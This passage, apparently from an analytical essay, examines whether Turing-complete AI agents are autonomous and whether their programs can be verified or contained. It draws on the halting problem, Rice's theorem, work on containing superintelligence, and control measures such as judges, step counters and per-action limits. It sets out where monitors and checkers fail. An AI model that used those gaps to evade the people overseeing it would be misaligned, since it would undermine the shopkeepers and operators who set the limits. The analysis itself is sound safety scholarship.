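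The finding depends partly on how Guerzhoy sorts the arguments. By default, he treats any claim that models lack some mechanism as a claim about learnability, and other readers might put some of those arguments in type 4. His reading still has a practical advantage, because people can test claims about learning. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that neither GPT-2 nor any other model trained purely on text could complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". Guerzhoy notes that GPT-3's success in doing so counted against their prediction.

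Turing completeness is a good answer to the claim that an agent could never carry out some computable procedure, but it doesn't answer arguments of types 2 and 3. If Guerzhoy is right, much of the disagreement is about type 3.

### The dispute over van Rooij's theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved a type 3 argument. They accept that human thinking may be a kind of computation, but deny that this makes it feasible to build.

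They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She has unlimited access to error-free examples of situations and of what people do in them, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit, whose behavior is slightly more human-like than chance:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

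Here *s* is a situation described in *n* bits, *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviors that a person might show in *s*. The fraction is the chance that a random guess is human-like, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that may shrink as situations get more complex, though not too quickly. Ingenia's method doesn't have to succeed every time.

The proof relies on a different problem, already known to be intractable under standard assumptions. Someone provides pairs of inputs and outputs and guarantees that either a short, fast program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The problem is to find out which is true. If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could run it on the pairs and test the result on new ones. A result better than chance would mean that a good program exists, and repeated failure would mean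 that none does. Her method would then solve an intractable problem efficiently, which is a contradiction.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no efficient method for Ingenia's task can exist, and that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy" that only appears human-like.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the gap in the proof. The pairs in the intractable problem can follow almost any pattern, as long as a fast program can generate them, but Ingenia's examples all come from human behavior. A method could learn human behavior well and still fail on the arbitrary patterns, in which case there is no contradiction.

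To show that something must be wrong with the proof, he replaces "human behavior" in it with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to label those photographs is also intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would also imply that learning a trivial task, such as telling dark images from bright ones, is intractable.

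Guerzhoy considers that someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behavior may include arbitrary patterns, since people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm. He replies that people may stick to known algorithms or ones close to them, and that a learner's task gets easier if the examples include what people write down as they work. He claims only that nobody has proved that human behavior is unlearnable.

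Guerzhoy is right about the proof. It shows that no efficient method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program could predict, which is close to what computer scientists have known since the 1980s. To reach the stronger conclusion, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behavior is one of the hard cases. The dispute continues, and *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article, still presents the theorem as a reason AI systems can't scale up to human thinking.

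In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing them is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is suggestive, but tractability concerns how the computation required grows with the size of a problem, and one success on one planet is weak evidence about that growth. Evolution also had billions of years and a whole planet, and no company has those resources.

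### When a trained model supplies the program

The best reply to the objection is that someone has already done most of the search for useful programs. A shopkeeper who wants a program to match payments to orders can describe it to a language model and have a working version within minutes, without having to try 100-bit strings.

Levin's search helps show how much difference training makes. Suppose the program has 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits. The chance of producing that exact text by flipping coins is 1 in 2^8,000, or about 1 in 10^2,408. If a trained model writes a working version one time in ten, the shopkeeper needs ten attempts on average. In Levin's terms, training has in effect cut the program's length from 8,000 bits to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

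Training a leading model can still cost more than a hundred million dollars, and it uses text and code that people spent decades writing. But a company trains a model once, and millions of people can then use it for different tasks. Training also avoids the problem in van Rooij's theorem, because a model only has to learn the kinds of patterns that people need, not every possible pattern.

The reply works best where tests are quick and failures do little harm. The shopkeeper can run the payment program on last month's records and ask for another if it fails. She can't test a policy for running the whole shop in the same way. If each trial takes a year and one policy in ten is good enough, she should expect to wait ten years, and some of the failures may bankrupt her. She might test parts of the policy separately or in a simulated shop, but a policy can pass those tests and still fail with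 real customers. She also can't know in advance that the figure is one in ten. For an unfamiliar kind of business it might be one in a million, and she can only find out by trying policies.

The reply makes it plausible that people can build agents for many kinds of work, but it does so by changing the argument. An untrained network with the right codebook is as universal as the best model, but it would not help the shopkeeper. Training helps her by making good programs likely, and the evidence for that comes from what trained models do.

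Turing completeness is still part of the reply, because something has to run whatever program the model writes. The model might write a stock-forecasting program one day and a refund procedure the next, and a general-purpose computer can run both without anyone rebuilding it. If the scaffold could only look up prices, the model could still write the refund procedure, but the agent couldn't run it.

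## The objection that acting in the world takes more than computing

A general-purpose computer can run a refund procedure that a model has written, but it can't refund a customer without access to the shop's bank account. Turing completeness concerns which functions a system can compute from input to output, not where the input comes from or what happens to the output.

So a skeptic can grant that a scaffolded model can compute anything computable and still object that running a shop takes more than computing.

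### One program with three connections

A program might read a shop's invoices and write lines such as "pay $400 to Hill Farm". If it runs on a laptop with no network, the line stays on the screen until someone reads it. If it has an email account, it can send the line to the shop's bookkeeper, who may act on it or ignore it. If it has access to the bank's payment system, it pays Hill Farm $400.

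The program computes the same function in all three cases. If it can also run Python, it can compute every computable function in each case, so the bank account does not let it compute any more. The agent's policy π can stay the same, because the connections affect only what `carry_out` does with an action and what comes back as a result.

*The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, by Aaronson, makes this point with a joke about a researcher who spends a decade attacking the Church–Turing thesis because Turing machines can't toast bread. The researcher's new model of computation includes toasting as a basic operation. Aaronson replies that anyone who wants toast should connect the machine to a toaster, which it can then easily control. Nobody ever claimed that a Turing machine could act on the world without suitable equipment. The argument about autonomy therefore depends as much on its fourth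 premise, that tools turn outputs into actions, as on any theorem.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade this kind of reach as part of efficacy. An agent with only a few minor actions gets 1 out of 5 if it acts in a simulation, 2 if people have to carry out its suggestions, and 3 if it handles physical objects itself. They warn that a single model's profile "may vary hugely" with its tools and surroundings. A bank transfer can ruin a shop, but it fits their scale awkwardly because it needs no human go-between and moves no physical object.

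### A language model with a robot's body

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced every task five times, then tried it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice. One of the models was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

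Connecting Astra, a general-purpose model, to the simulator let it move a robot and observe the results, but did not enlarge the class of functions it can compute. Because the robot was simulated, it could not affect physical objects.

People have also connected language models to real machines. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes an OpenAI employee who gave the earlier GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth version, Williams found the results "astonishingly good".

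The type of connection also matters. In Anthropic's robot tests, models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller or used simple tools for orientation. Two agents with the same model may therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

Acting in the world also requires speed. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* points out that slow thinking and limited internet speeds cause long delays between a model's commands. The definition of a Turing machine sets no time limit on each step, but a robot that is losing its balance has to correct itself before it falls.

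### Wegner's claim that interaction is more powerful

A robot also needs information that doesn't exist when it starts, such as where a cup landed after it slipped. A Turing machine, as Turing defined it, has its whole input on the tape before the first step. Peter Wegner (1997), a computer scientist at Brown University, used this difference to argue that interaction is more powerful than algorithms.

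Wegner used "algorithm" to mean a procedure that turns an input into an output without responding to its surroundings. Driving home doesn't fit this definition because the driver has to respond to traffic. Checking a bank balance doesn't fit either, because the answer depends on deposits and withdrawals that the checking operation can't predict. He defined an *interaction machine* as a Turing machine with added input and output actions, and claimed that no ordinary Turing machine could match its behavior.

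Peter Wegner's formal evidence was that no finite tape can hold an interaction machine's input, because an adversary can always extend whatever is on the tape. If the interaction never ends, the input is an infinite sequence, and even an infinite list can't include every such sequence.

Wegner's most striking example is a machine that only repeats what it receives:

```
repeat:
    input(message)
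    output(message)
```

A person who knows nothing about chess can play two masters at once by copying each master's moves onto the other's board. The masters are then playing each other, so the person wins one game and loses the other, or draws both. Wegner compared this method to the work of a manager who relies on subordinates to solve problems.

### Why a Turing machine can still compute each reply

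Several computer scientists answered that nothing in an interaction is beyond a Turing machine. Let *h*ₜ be the history up to step *t*, meaning everything the system has received and sent. The interaction then consists of two operations, repeated:

*a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ)

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ, followed by *a*ₜ and the next input

The history is a finite string at every step, so a Turing machine can compute the reply if π is computable. The infinite sequence never has to fit on a tape. Wegner was right that nobody can list all such sequences, but one short program can handle any of them. For example, a program that keeps a running total gives the right answer after each number, whatever the numbers are.

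In *Principles of Problem Solving*, a blog post answering a later article by Wegner and Dina Goldin, Fortnow (2006) accepts that the original one-tape machine does not model interaction. The machine doesn't model multiple processors or random-access memory either, but it can simulate the computing in all three.

Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation?*, propose a practical demonstration. Someone teaches a computer by typing to it while a recorder saves every keystroke on paper tape. If a second, identical computer with the same program reads that tape, it goes through the same states and produces the same outputs. Cockshott and Michaelson also show how to make an ordinary Turing machine keep accepting input, by replacing every halt with a return to the starting state and keeping the working tape for the next round.

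Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, trace the dispute to Wegner's definition of computability, which differs markedly from the classical one. In the comments on Fortnow's post, Goldin objected that critics called the idea both wrong and trivial, and asked how it could be both. One answer is that the idea combines a true but fairly obvious claim, that a Turing machine needs extra equipment to hold a conversation, with a false one, that the equipment lets it compute replies that no Turing machine could.

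### What remains of Wegner's point

The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, a note for students, criticizes all of Wegner's arguments but credits him with a good idea. Another commenter on Fortnow's post used cross-examination to illustrate what that idea might be. A lawyer who hears each answer before choosing the next question has an advantage over one who must write down twenty questions beforehand. To match the first lawyer, the second would need a plan covering every possible series of answers. If the answers are yes or no and each leads to a different follow-up, that plan contains 1,048,575 questions (2^20 − 1), though the lawyer will ask only twenty of them.

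Inputs can depend on earlier outputs, so a recording of one program's inputs may not show what inputs a different program would have received. Cockshott and Michaelson's second computer repeats the conversation only because it runs the same program as the first. Suppose a shop's agent refused a customer a discount last year, and the customer left. If a new agent would have offered the discount, the old records don't show whether the customer would have stayed, so the shopkeeper can't use them to test a policy for the whole shop.

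The world also supplies information that computing alone cannot. Cockshott and Michaelson imagine a computer with a blank disk and a program on a chip that holds 2^19 bits, or 64 kilobytes. Without input, however long the computer runs, its disk and output will contain little more than 2^19 bits of information, because a program of about that length could regenerate them. A keyboard or a network connection removes that limit. Without one, a universal machine could run the shop's program forever and still have no record of what a customer ordered this morning.

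The copying trick in chess shows that a system can achieve a lot with almost no computing of its own. The copier needs to remember only one move at a time, so it is far from Turing complete, but it plays like a master as long as it has masters to copy.

### What a shop agent needs besides a program

To run a shop for a year, an agent needs access to the stock list, the email account and the bank account, and permission to use them. The bank may let it see the balance but not make payments, or may refuse any payment above $500. The agent stops when it needs a password it doesn't have, however good its program is.

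An AI acting in the world also needs computing time, which someone has to pay for. If each pass through its loop takes ten seconds and costs two cents, a year of continuous running takes about 3.15 million passes and costs about $63,000. The theorems assume unlimited time and memory at no charge.

The goal also has to last. In the simple scaffold from the first section, the goal is the first entry in `memory`, but it reaches the model only if `choose_text` includes it in the context. If a summary leaves it out, the model may keep answering emails without taking into account that the shop is supposed to make a profit.

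The agent also has to find out what its actions did. If someone deleted `result` from the line that updates `memory`, the loop would still run, but the agent would keep ordering from a supplier that had closed.

A capable agent might get some of these things itself. With only an email account, it could ask the shopkeeper for access to the bank, or offer to earn the money for its computing time. This weakens the objection, since an agent may gain connections it didn't start with. But it needs at least one channel to begin with, and the shopkeeper can refuse its requests.

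### How published frameworks separate these properties

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish it from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it works through calculations in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

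"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" describes five levels, each named for the user's role, and applies all five to one agent. At every level, the agent has the same model and tools, and the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Does the research, with suggestions and summaries from the agent |
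| 2 | Collaborator | Divides the work with the agent and can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the plan and answers the agent's questions |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and confirms important choices |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only shut the agent off |

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from decisions about capability. But their proposed test partly measures capability. The tester first runs the agent alone and rates it level 5 if it reaches a required success rate. Otherwise the tester adds approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. A better model with the same settings would need less help and get a higher level. A user can give an incapable agent level 5 freedom by letting it work unsupervised, but it won't accomplish much.

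Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems on separate scales from 0 to 5.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The paper gives AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go, the same autonomy rating as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which handles many kinds of work. The ratings are judgments, not measurements. But all four systems run on computers that are Turing complete in the same sense as a laptop, so Turing completeness can't explain any of the differences between them.

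### Whether a goal in a prompt is the agent's own

The shop agent's goal comes from a person. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, so the user can be another agent. For example, a chatbot that asks a medical agent for information is that agent's user. But the chatbot asks only because a person asked it something first.

Researchers disagree about whether it matters where an agent's goal comes from. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a 1997 definition, in which an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", with one from 1999, in which an agent only has to meet its "design objectives". An agent that gets its goal from a prompt clearly fits the second definition.

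Whether it fits the first depends on what makes a goal one's own. How an agent responds when someone tries to change its goal from outside is a better test than where the goal came from, because people get hunger from evolution and many of their ambitions from their parents. If the shopkeeper edits the first entry in `memory` from "make a profit" to "sell everything by Friday", an ordinary agent will start cutting prices, whereas an employee given the same instruction might argue or quit. By this test, the agent's goal belongs to whoever controls the text.

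Some of an agent's aims pass the test better. The agent may decide to look for a cheaper supplier without being told to, but that aim would disappear along with the goal it serves. Training can produce more stable aims, such as a refusal to write scam emails whatever the prompt says. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve their highest level of goal complexity for agents that can generate their own goals without limit, and rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet one level below.

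None of this affects autonomy in the working sense, which a system can have while pursuing a goal someone else gave it. Anyone who thinks autonomy requires self-chosen goals needs an argument beyond Turing completeness, because a universal machine will run any program someone writes on its tape, whatever goal the program serves.

### Whether an autonomous agent must be Turing complete

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, reverses the usual argument and claims that autonomy requires Turing completeness. Azadi calls an agent autonomous if it has internal states that don't depend only on its present input, its internal logic helps determine its actions, and it can read from and write to its environment. The paper's first theorem is that any such agent aiming to achieve arbitrary goals must be Turing complete.

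A robot lawnmower shows why the part about arbitrary goals matters. Suppose it works like this:

```
mow:     cut grass; if battery < 20%, switch to return
return:  drive to the dock; on arrival, switch to charge
charge:  wait; if battery > 95%, switch to mow
```

With the battery at 50%, the mower cuts grass if it was already mowing and waits if it was charging, so its state depends on its history and its actions depend on its state. It also senses the battery and changes the lawn. It therefore meets all three conditions and can work all summer without anyone directing it, though it can't add two numbers.

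In the proof, Azadi matches each state of a universal Turing machine to a state of the agent, uses the environment as the tape, and sets the agent's internal logic to follow the machine's rules. This shows that *some* agent that meets the three conditions is Turing complete, but not that every such agent is. The mower has only three states, too few to match the fifteen of U15,2, and its rules are fixed.

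The theorem as stated covers only agents that can achieve arbitrary goals, so the mower, which has one goal, doesn't refute it. But if "arbitrary goals" include carrying out any computation, an agent that can achieve them is Turing complete by definition, and the three conditions are unnecessary. If they don't include that, the proof fails, because its central step gives the agent the goal of simulating a universal machine. Azadi later drops the restriction in a corollary about "every autonomous system", and the mower is a counterexample to that corollary.

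People who believe in AI autonomy can't easily use the paper, since it says that AI systems "cannot possess genuine agency or autonomy". That claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's proof, in which the autonomous agent follows a table of rules just as a program does.

An agent does need a general-purpose computer if it must be ready for any computing task its owner might think of. This requirement comes from the range of possible tasks, so it doesn't apply to a machine with a single job, such as a robotic lawnmower.

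## The argument that general-purpose programs cannot be fully predicted or restricted

An agent that must be ready for any computing task needs a general-purpose computer, and whoever provides it may want to know beforehand what the agent's programs will do. Suppose a shop's agent writes a program to tidy up old invoices, and the shopkeeper wants to make sure it will never pay anyone. Nobody can build a checker that correctly determines, for every program, whether it will ever make a payment.

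Some writers conclude that people can't reliably control general-purpose AI. Like the argument for autonomy, their argument starts from universality, but it concerns the limits of what people can know about a system rather than the system's abilities.

### The halting problem

The proof begins with a simpler question, whether a program will ever stop. Suppose someone has written `halts(p, x)`, which reads the text of any program *p* and any input *x* and always returns the right answer: "yes" if *p* eventually stops on *x*, and "no" if it runs forever. Then anyone can write this program:

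```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) = "yes": loop forever
    otherwise: stop
```

A program's text is a string, so a program can take its own text as input. Suppose `contrary` runs on its own text. If `halts` returns "yes", meaning that `contrary` stops, then `contrary` loops forever. If `halts` returns "no", `contrary` stops. Both answers are wrong, so `halts` can't always be right, whatever method it uses.

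This is the *halting problem*, and its undecidability goes back to Turing's 1936 paper. If a program stops, running it for long enough will confirm that. But no procedure can confirm that a program runs forever in every case where it does. If one could, you could alternate steps of the two procedures, and one of them would always finish eventually, so together they would implement `halts`.

### From halting to "never makes a payment"

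Take any program *p* and input *x*, and write a new program around them:

```
q:
    run p on x, with no connection to the bank
    pay()
```

For any program *p* and input *x*, you can write a program *q* that simulates *p* on *x* and then calls `pay()`, even if you don't know whether *p* stops. *q* makes a payment exactly when *p* stops on *x*. So a checker that could tell, for every program, whether it ever makes a payment could also tell whether *p* stops on *x*. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists. The same proof works for any other action in place of `pay()`.

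Even a very short program can be hard to judge, as Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows with an example along these lines:

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes: n = n + 2
pay()
```

This program never pays if Goldbach's conjecture is true, meaning that every even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes. The conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle's paper appeared in November 2026. No counterexample is known below 4 × 10^18, so a test run would show nothing wrong, but certifying that the program never pays would mean proving the conjecture.

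### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a general version. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial property of the function that a program computes is undecidable. A property, such as "returns 0 for some input", is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't.

The proof follows the same pattern. A program that never stops on any input computes a function with no values. We can assume this empty function lacks the property, because otherwise we can use the opposite property, and a test for one is a test for the other. Some program *g* has the property, because the property is non-trivial. For any program *p* and input *x*, we can write a new program that, on input *y*, first runs *p* on *x* and then returns *g*(*y*). If *p* stops on *x*, the new program computes the same function as *g* and has the property. If *p* never stops on *x*, the new program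 computes the empty function and lacks the property. A test for the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. A checker can easily tell whether a program has fewer than 1,000 characters or contains the instruction `pay`. If that instruction is the only way to make a payment, a checker that rejects every program containing it would keep the shop's money safe, but would also reject programs in which the instruction never runs.

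Pérez-Acle extended the analysis from functions to visible actions and found that a procedure can confirm exactly those rules that a finite record of events can establish regardless of what happens later. For example, a record that contains a payment proves that the program makes a payment, but no finite record can prove that it never will.

| Rule | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every case of compliance? |
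|---|---|---|
| Never make a payment | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |
| Make no payment in the first *T* steps | Yes | Yes |

Agents have the same problem because of their tools. A single call to a language model always finishes, but a program that the model runs through a tool may not. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that requests a harmless program to be run on an input and then, if that program returns an answer, requests a dangerous one. The agent's policy is easy to read, but whether it makes the dangerous request depends on whether the harmless program stops.

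### Felten and Doctorow on restricted computers

People were drawing policy lessons from universality well before language models. The computer scientist Ed Felten did so in *The Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He had heard at a conference in Washington that policymakers saw the general-purpose computer as a threat to copyright and to "our entire future". Felten answered that a designer must choose between a computer that can do everything any other computer can do and a device that can do only a tiny fraction of all interesting computations. He added that he didn't know how to explain this without technical language.

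Part of the explanation is that computations can be combined. A computer that could do everything except add up a column of figures could still get the total by computing the total plus one and then subtracting one. To remove one function, a designer must also remove every combination of other functions that produces it, and there is no natural point at which to stop removing them.

But Felten overstated the point, because there are useful systems in between. *Total* programming languages, which *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* mentions as an active area of research, guarantee that every program stops. A language can guarantee this by allowing only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Such a language isn't Turing complete, but it can express any computation that finishes within 2^*n* steps on an input of *n* symbols, which covers nearly everything a shop would want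 to run.

A total language does always leave something out. List its programs that turn one number into another as *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on, and define

*d*(*n*) = *p*ₙ(*n*) + 1

An ordinary computer can compute *d*(*n*) for every *n*, since every program on the list stops. But *d* isn't on the list, because it differs from the first program on input 1, from the second on input 2, and so on. Felten is therefore right that no restricted computer can do everything an ordinary one can except run forever, but he is wrong that restricting a computer leaves it almost useless.

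In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a hacker conference, the writer and activist Cory Doctorow (2011) developed the political side of the argument by comparing computers with cars and wheels. A legislator can ban hands-free phones from cars, and they will still be cars, but nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers. Doctorow argued that computers are like wheels in this respect, but that legislators tend to think of a program as a feature, like the phone, and so assume that a manufacturer can make a computer that doesn't run spreadsheets.

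According to Doctorow, what manufacturers sell as an "appliance" is usually a complete computer with extra software that stops its owner from running unapproved programs. He called this software spyware because it enforces other people's rules on the owner's machine, often secretly. For example, he said, Sony distributed six million audio CDs that installed hidden software to stop people from copying the music.

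Doctorow's technical claim holds for computations but not for actions. A universal machine can always work out a spreadsheet's totals in some other way, but it can't make payments if its builder leaves out the connection to the bank. The shopkeeper's case also differs from Sony's because she owns the computer. Doctorow wanted owners to be able to "set meaningful policy" on their devices, and she does that when she limits her own agent.

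### Alfonseca and colleagues on superintelligence

The best-known application to AI is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). A *superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. Alfonseca and colleagues call it containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when its program would harm humans and allows it to act otherwise.

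They assume, generously to the other side, that someone can state perfect rules against harm in a programming language. They also assume that:

- the machine's program can simulate a universal Turing machine;
- its input, the state of the world, can include any input for such a machine;
- its language contains an operation, `HarmHumans()`, that harms people and finishes in a finite time.

The proof is the reduction above, with `HarmHumans()` in place of `pay()`. No checker can determine for every program and input whether harm will follow, so no control strategy can make the right decision every time.

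The assumption about universality is reasonable for an agent that can run code, but the theorem depends more on its definition of containment. Under that definition, a strategy that also stops some harmless programs doesn't count as containment, and neither does leaving the machine switched off. The theorem therefore rules out only a strategy that prevents all harm without ever stopping a harmless program. It leaves open a strategy that prevents all harm but sometimes stops harmless programs, although the phrase "cannot be contained" suggests otherwise. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, makes an even broader claim.

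Alfonseca and colleagues are more careful in places. They write that in practice the best case is a small but nonzero error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. They also point out that people use smartphones every day without proof that the software is safe, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" uses Rice's theorem to argue that people may not even know when superintelligence has arrived, because no program can decide for every possible machine whether it is superintelligent. This inference is weak because people don't need to classify every possible machine and can test the particular one they are concerned about.

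### All programs and one program

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes the main objection. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers want to know about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is fully predictable. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras's theorem.

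Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this and replied that *formal verification*, which proves that software meets a specification, works only for restricted kinds of programs and inputs. They expected a superintelligence to need a Turing complete language and information about the whole world, because people would want its help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. CSER answered that even a very capable AI doesn't have to run arbitrary programs, since the problems people care about aren't arbitrary. This is plausible, but many agents already write and run programs that nobody chose in advance. Someone would have to check each one or restrict what it can do.

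One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples is now evidence against their argument. A *busy beaver* is a Turing machine that runs for the most steps before halting, among machines with the same number of states. Finding one requires knowing which machines of that size halt. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that researchers did not yet know whether about 40 machines with five states and two symbols halt. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) determined whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts when started on a blank tape. A computer checked the whole proof. The longest-running machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps.

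Their methods won't work for machines of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that, because of undecidability, the methods must keep getting more complex as the machines grow. Any method chosen in advance will also fail on some programs. Suppose a fixed set of axioms could prove every safe program safe without ever proving anything false. Then a checker could search through all possible proofs and eventually confirm each safe program, which the halting problem rules out. So for any such set of axioms, there is a safe program that it can't prove safe. Pérez-Acle showed that this program needs to be only slightly longer than the checker.

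Such programs may be rare in ordinary use. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, and about 1.6 percent performed a forbidden operation. Watching each program for eight steps missed 30 percent of the longest programs that did so, but watching for 128 steps missed none. Random instructions aren't much like the code that people or agents write, so these percentages are weak evidence about real software.

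*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested leading language models on programs from a software verification competition. The models predicted whether a program would stop almost as accurately as specialized tools did, but they were much worse at producing valid proofs and did worse on longer code. A shopkeeper might accept a prediction for a program that sorts invoices, but if the program could spend her money, she would want a proof or a strict limit.

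### Time limits and finite memory

A time limit makes the checker's question decidable. If the scaffold stops every program after an hour, the shopkeeper can run a copy for an hour with a dummy bank account and see whether it tries to pay anyone. The copy must receive the same inputs as the original, which is hard to arrange if the program reads live prices or waits for customers.

Pérez-Acle proved that even a cleverer checker can't always get the answer sooner by reading the code. Any checker that is always right must spend roughly the whole time limit on at least one short program. The proof adapts `contrary` to a deadline. A faster checker must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer, though it may still do well on most programs.

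Finite memory also makes the question decidable, since a program that gets no new input must eventually stop or repeat itself. But a program with only 40 bytes (320 bits) of memory has 2^320 possible states, about 2 × 10^96, and running it until it repeats could take many times the age of the universe. Franco and Gershenson found that even with limits on memory and running time, predicting an agent's safety is *PSPACE-complete*. It is therefore as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody knows an efficient method for such problems.

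So the theorem doesn't rule out a checker for programs with finite memory, but the shopkeeper can't use one that needs 10^96 steps.

### Building from parts with known properties

People can also avoid judging arbitrary programs by building only the kinds they know how to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, start with a finite set of components that provably have some property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This method can produce an unlimited number of systems, all of which have the property.

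Their simplest example is halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with a finite number of layers always finishes. To control what it outputs, they add a *judge*, a program that takes the input and output and returns "true" or "false". If the judge returns "false", the system replaces the output with one that passes. For a shop, the judge might reject any payment above $500, and the system would substitute "make no payment". The combined system always satisfies the judge, without anyone having to predict what the network will do.

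The network has to halt because the judge can't examine an output that never arrives. Putting the model in a loop removes the guarantee, even though each call finishes. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest giving the agent a goal of the form

*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*)

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C*(*t*) is a cost that grows with time *t* until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is much safer. It works whatever the agent is trying to do, whereas the formula works only if the agent really does maximize *U*.

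Melo and colleagues go too far when they write that guaranteed halting makes the system's other properties decidable. Consider this program:

```
on input n:
    run p on x for n steps
    if p has stopped: pay()
```

It finishes for every number *n*, but whether some *n* leads to a payment depends on whether *p* ever stops, which is undecidable. The claim is true for a single given input. It is also true if the inputs have a maximum length, as in the paper's neural network example, because a checker can then try them all. That may still take far too long, since a message of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, has roughly 10^301 possible versions. Melo and colleagues accept that decidable doesn't mean practical, and suggest keeping such searches to about 2^80 steps, which would take two weeks at 10^18 steps a second.

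Engineers already use the general approach. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier accepts only programs that it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are harmless. Such a verifier can do its job without classifying every program correctly, as long as it accepts all the programs that people need and none that break the rules.

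Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is the hard part of their design. A program can easily check whether a payment exceeds $500, but checking whether a reply to a customer is fair, or good for the business, requires a definition that nobody has.

### Stopping an action without predicting it

The bank can enforce the $500 limit without reading the agent's programs. It only has to check the amount of each request and refuse any above the limit. This blocks every payment over $500, even if the program that sent the request is universal and nobody knows whether it would ever have stopped.

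This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the bank judges each action when the program attempts it and doesn't have to predict what the program will do. More generally, according to *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020), a monitor can enforce a rule by watching a system run and stopping it, provided that a program can always tell whether the events so far break the rule.

Some rules don't meet that requirement. "Eventually answer every customer" is one, since a customer who has waited a month may still get an answer tomorrow. If the shopkeeper changes it to "answer within a day", a monitor can detect a missed deadline, but stopping the agent won't produce the answer. "Don't harm the business" fails because nobody can write a test for it. A series of small payments, each within the limit, might still ruin the shop. She could add a limit on the monthly total, but no list of limits will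 cover everything she means by harm.

### What the theorems imply for actual agents

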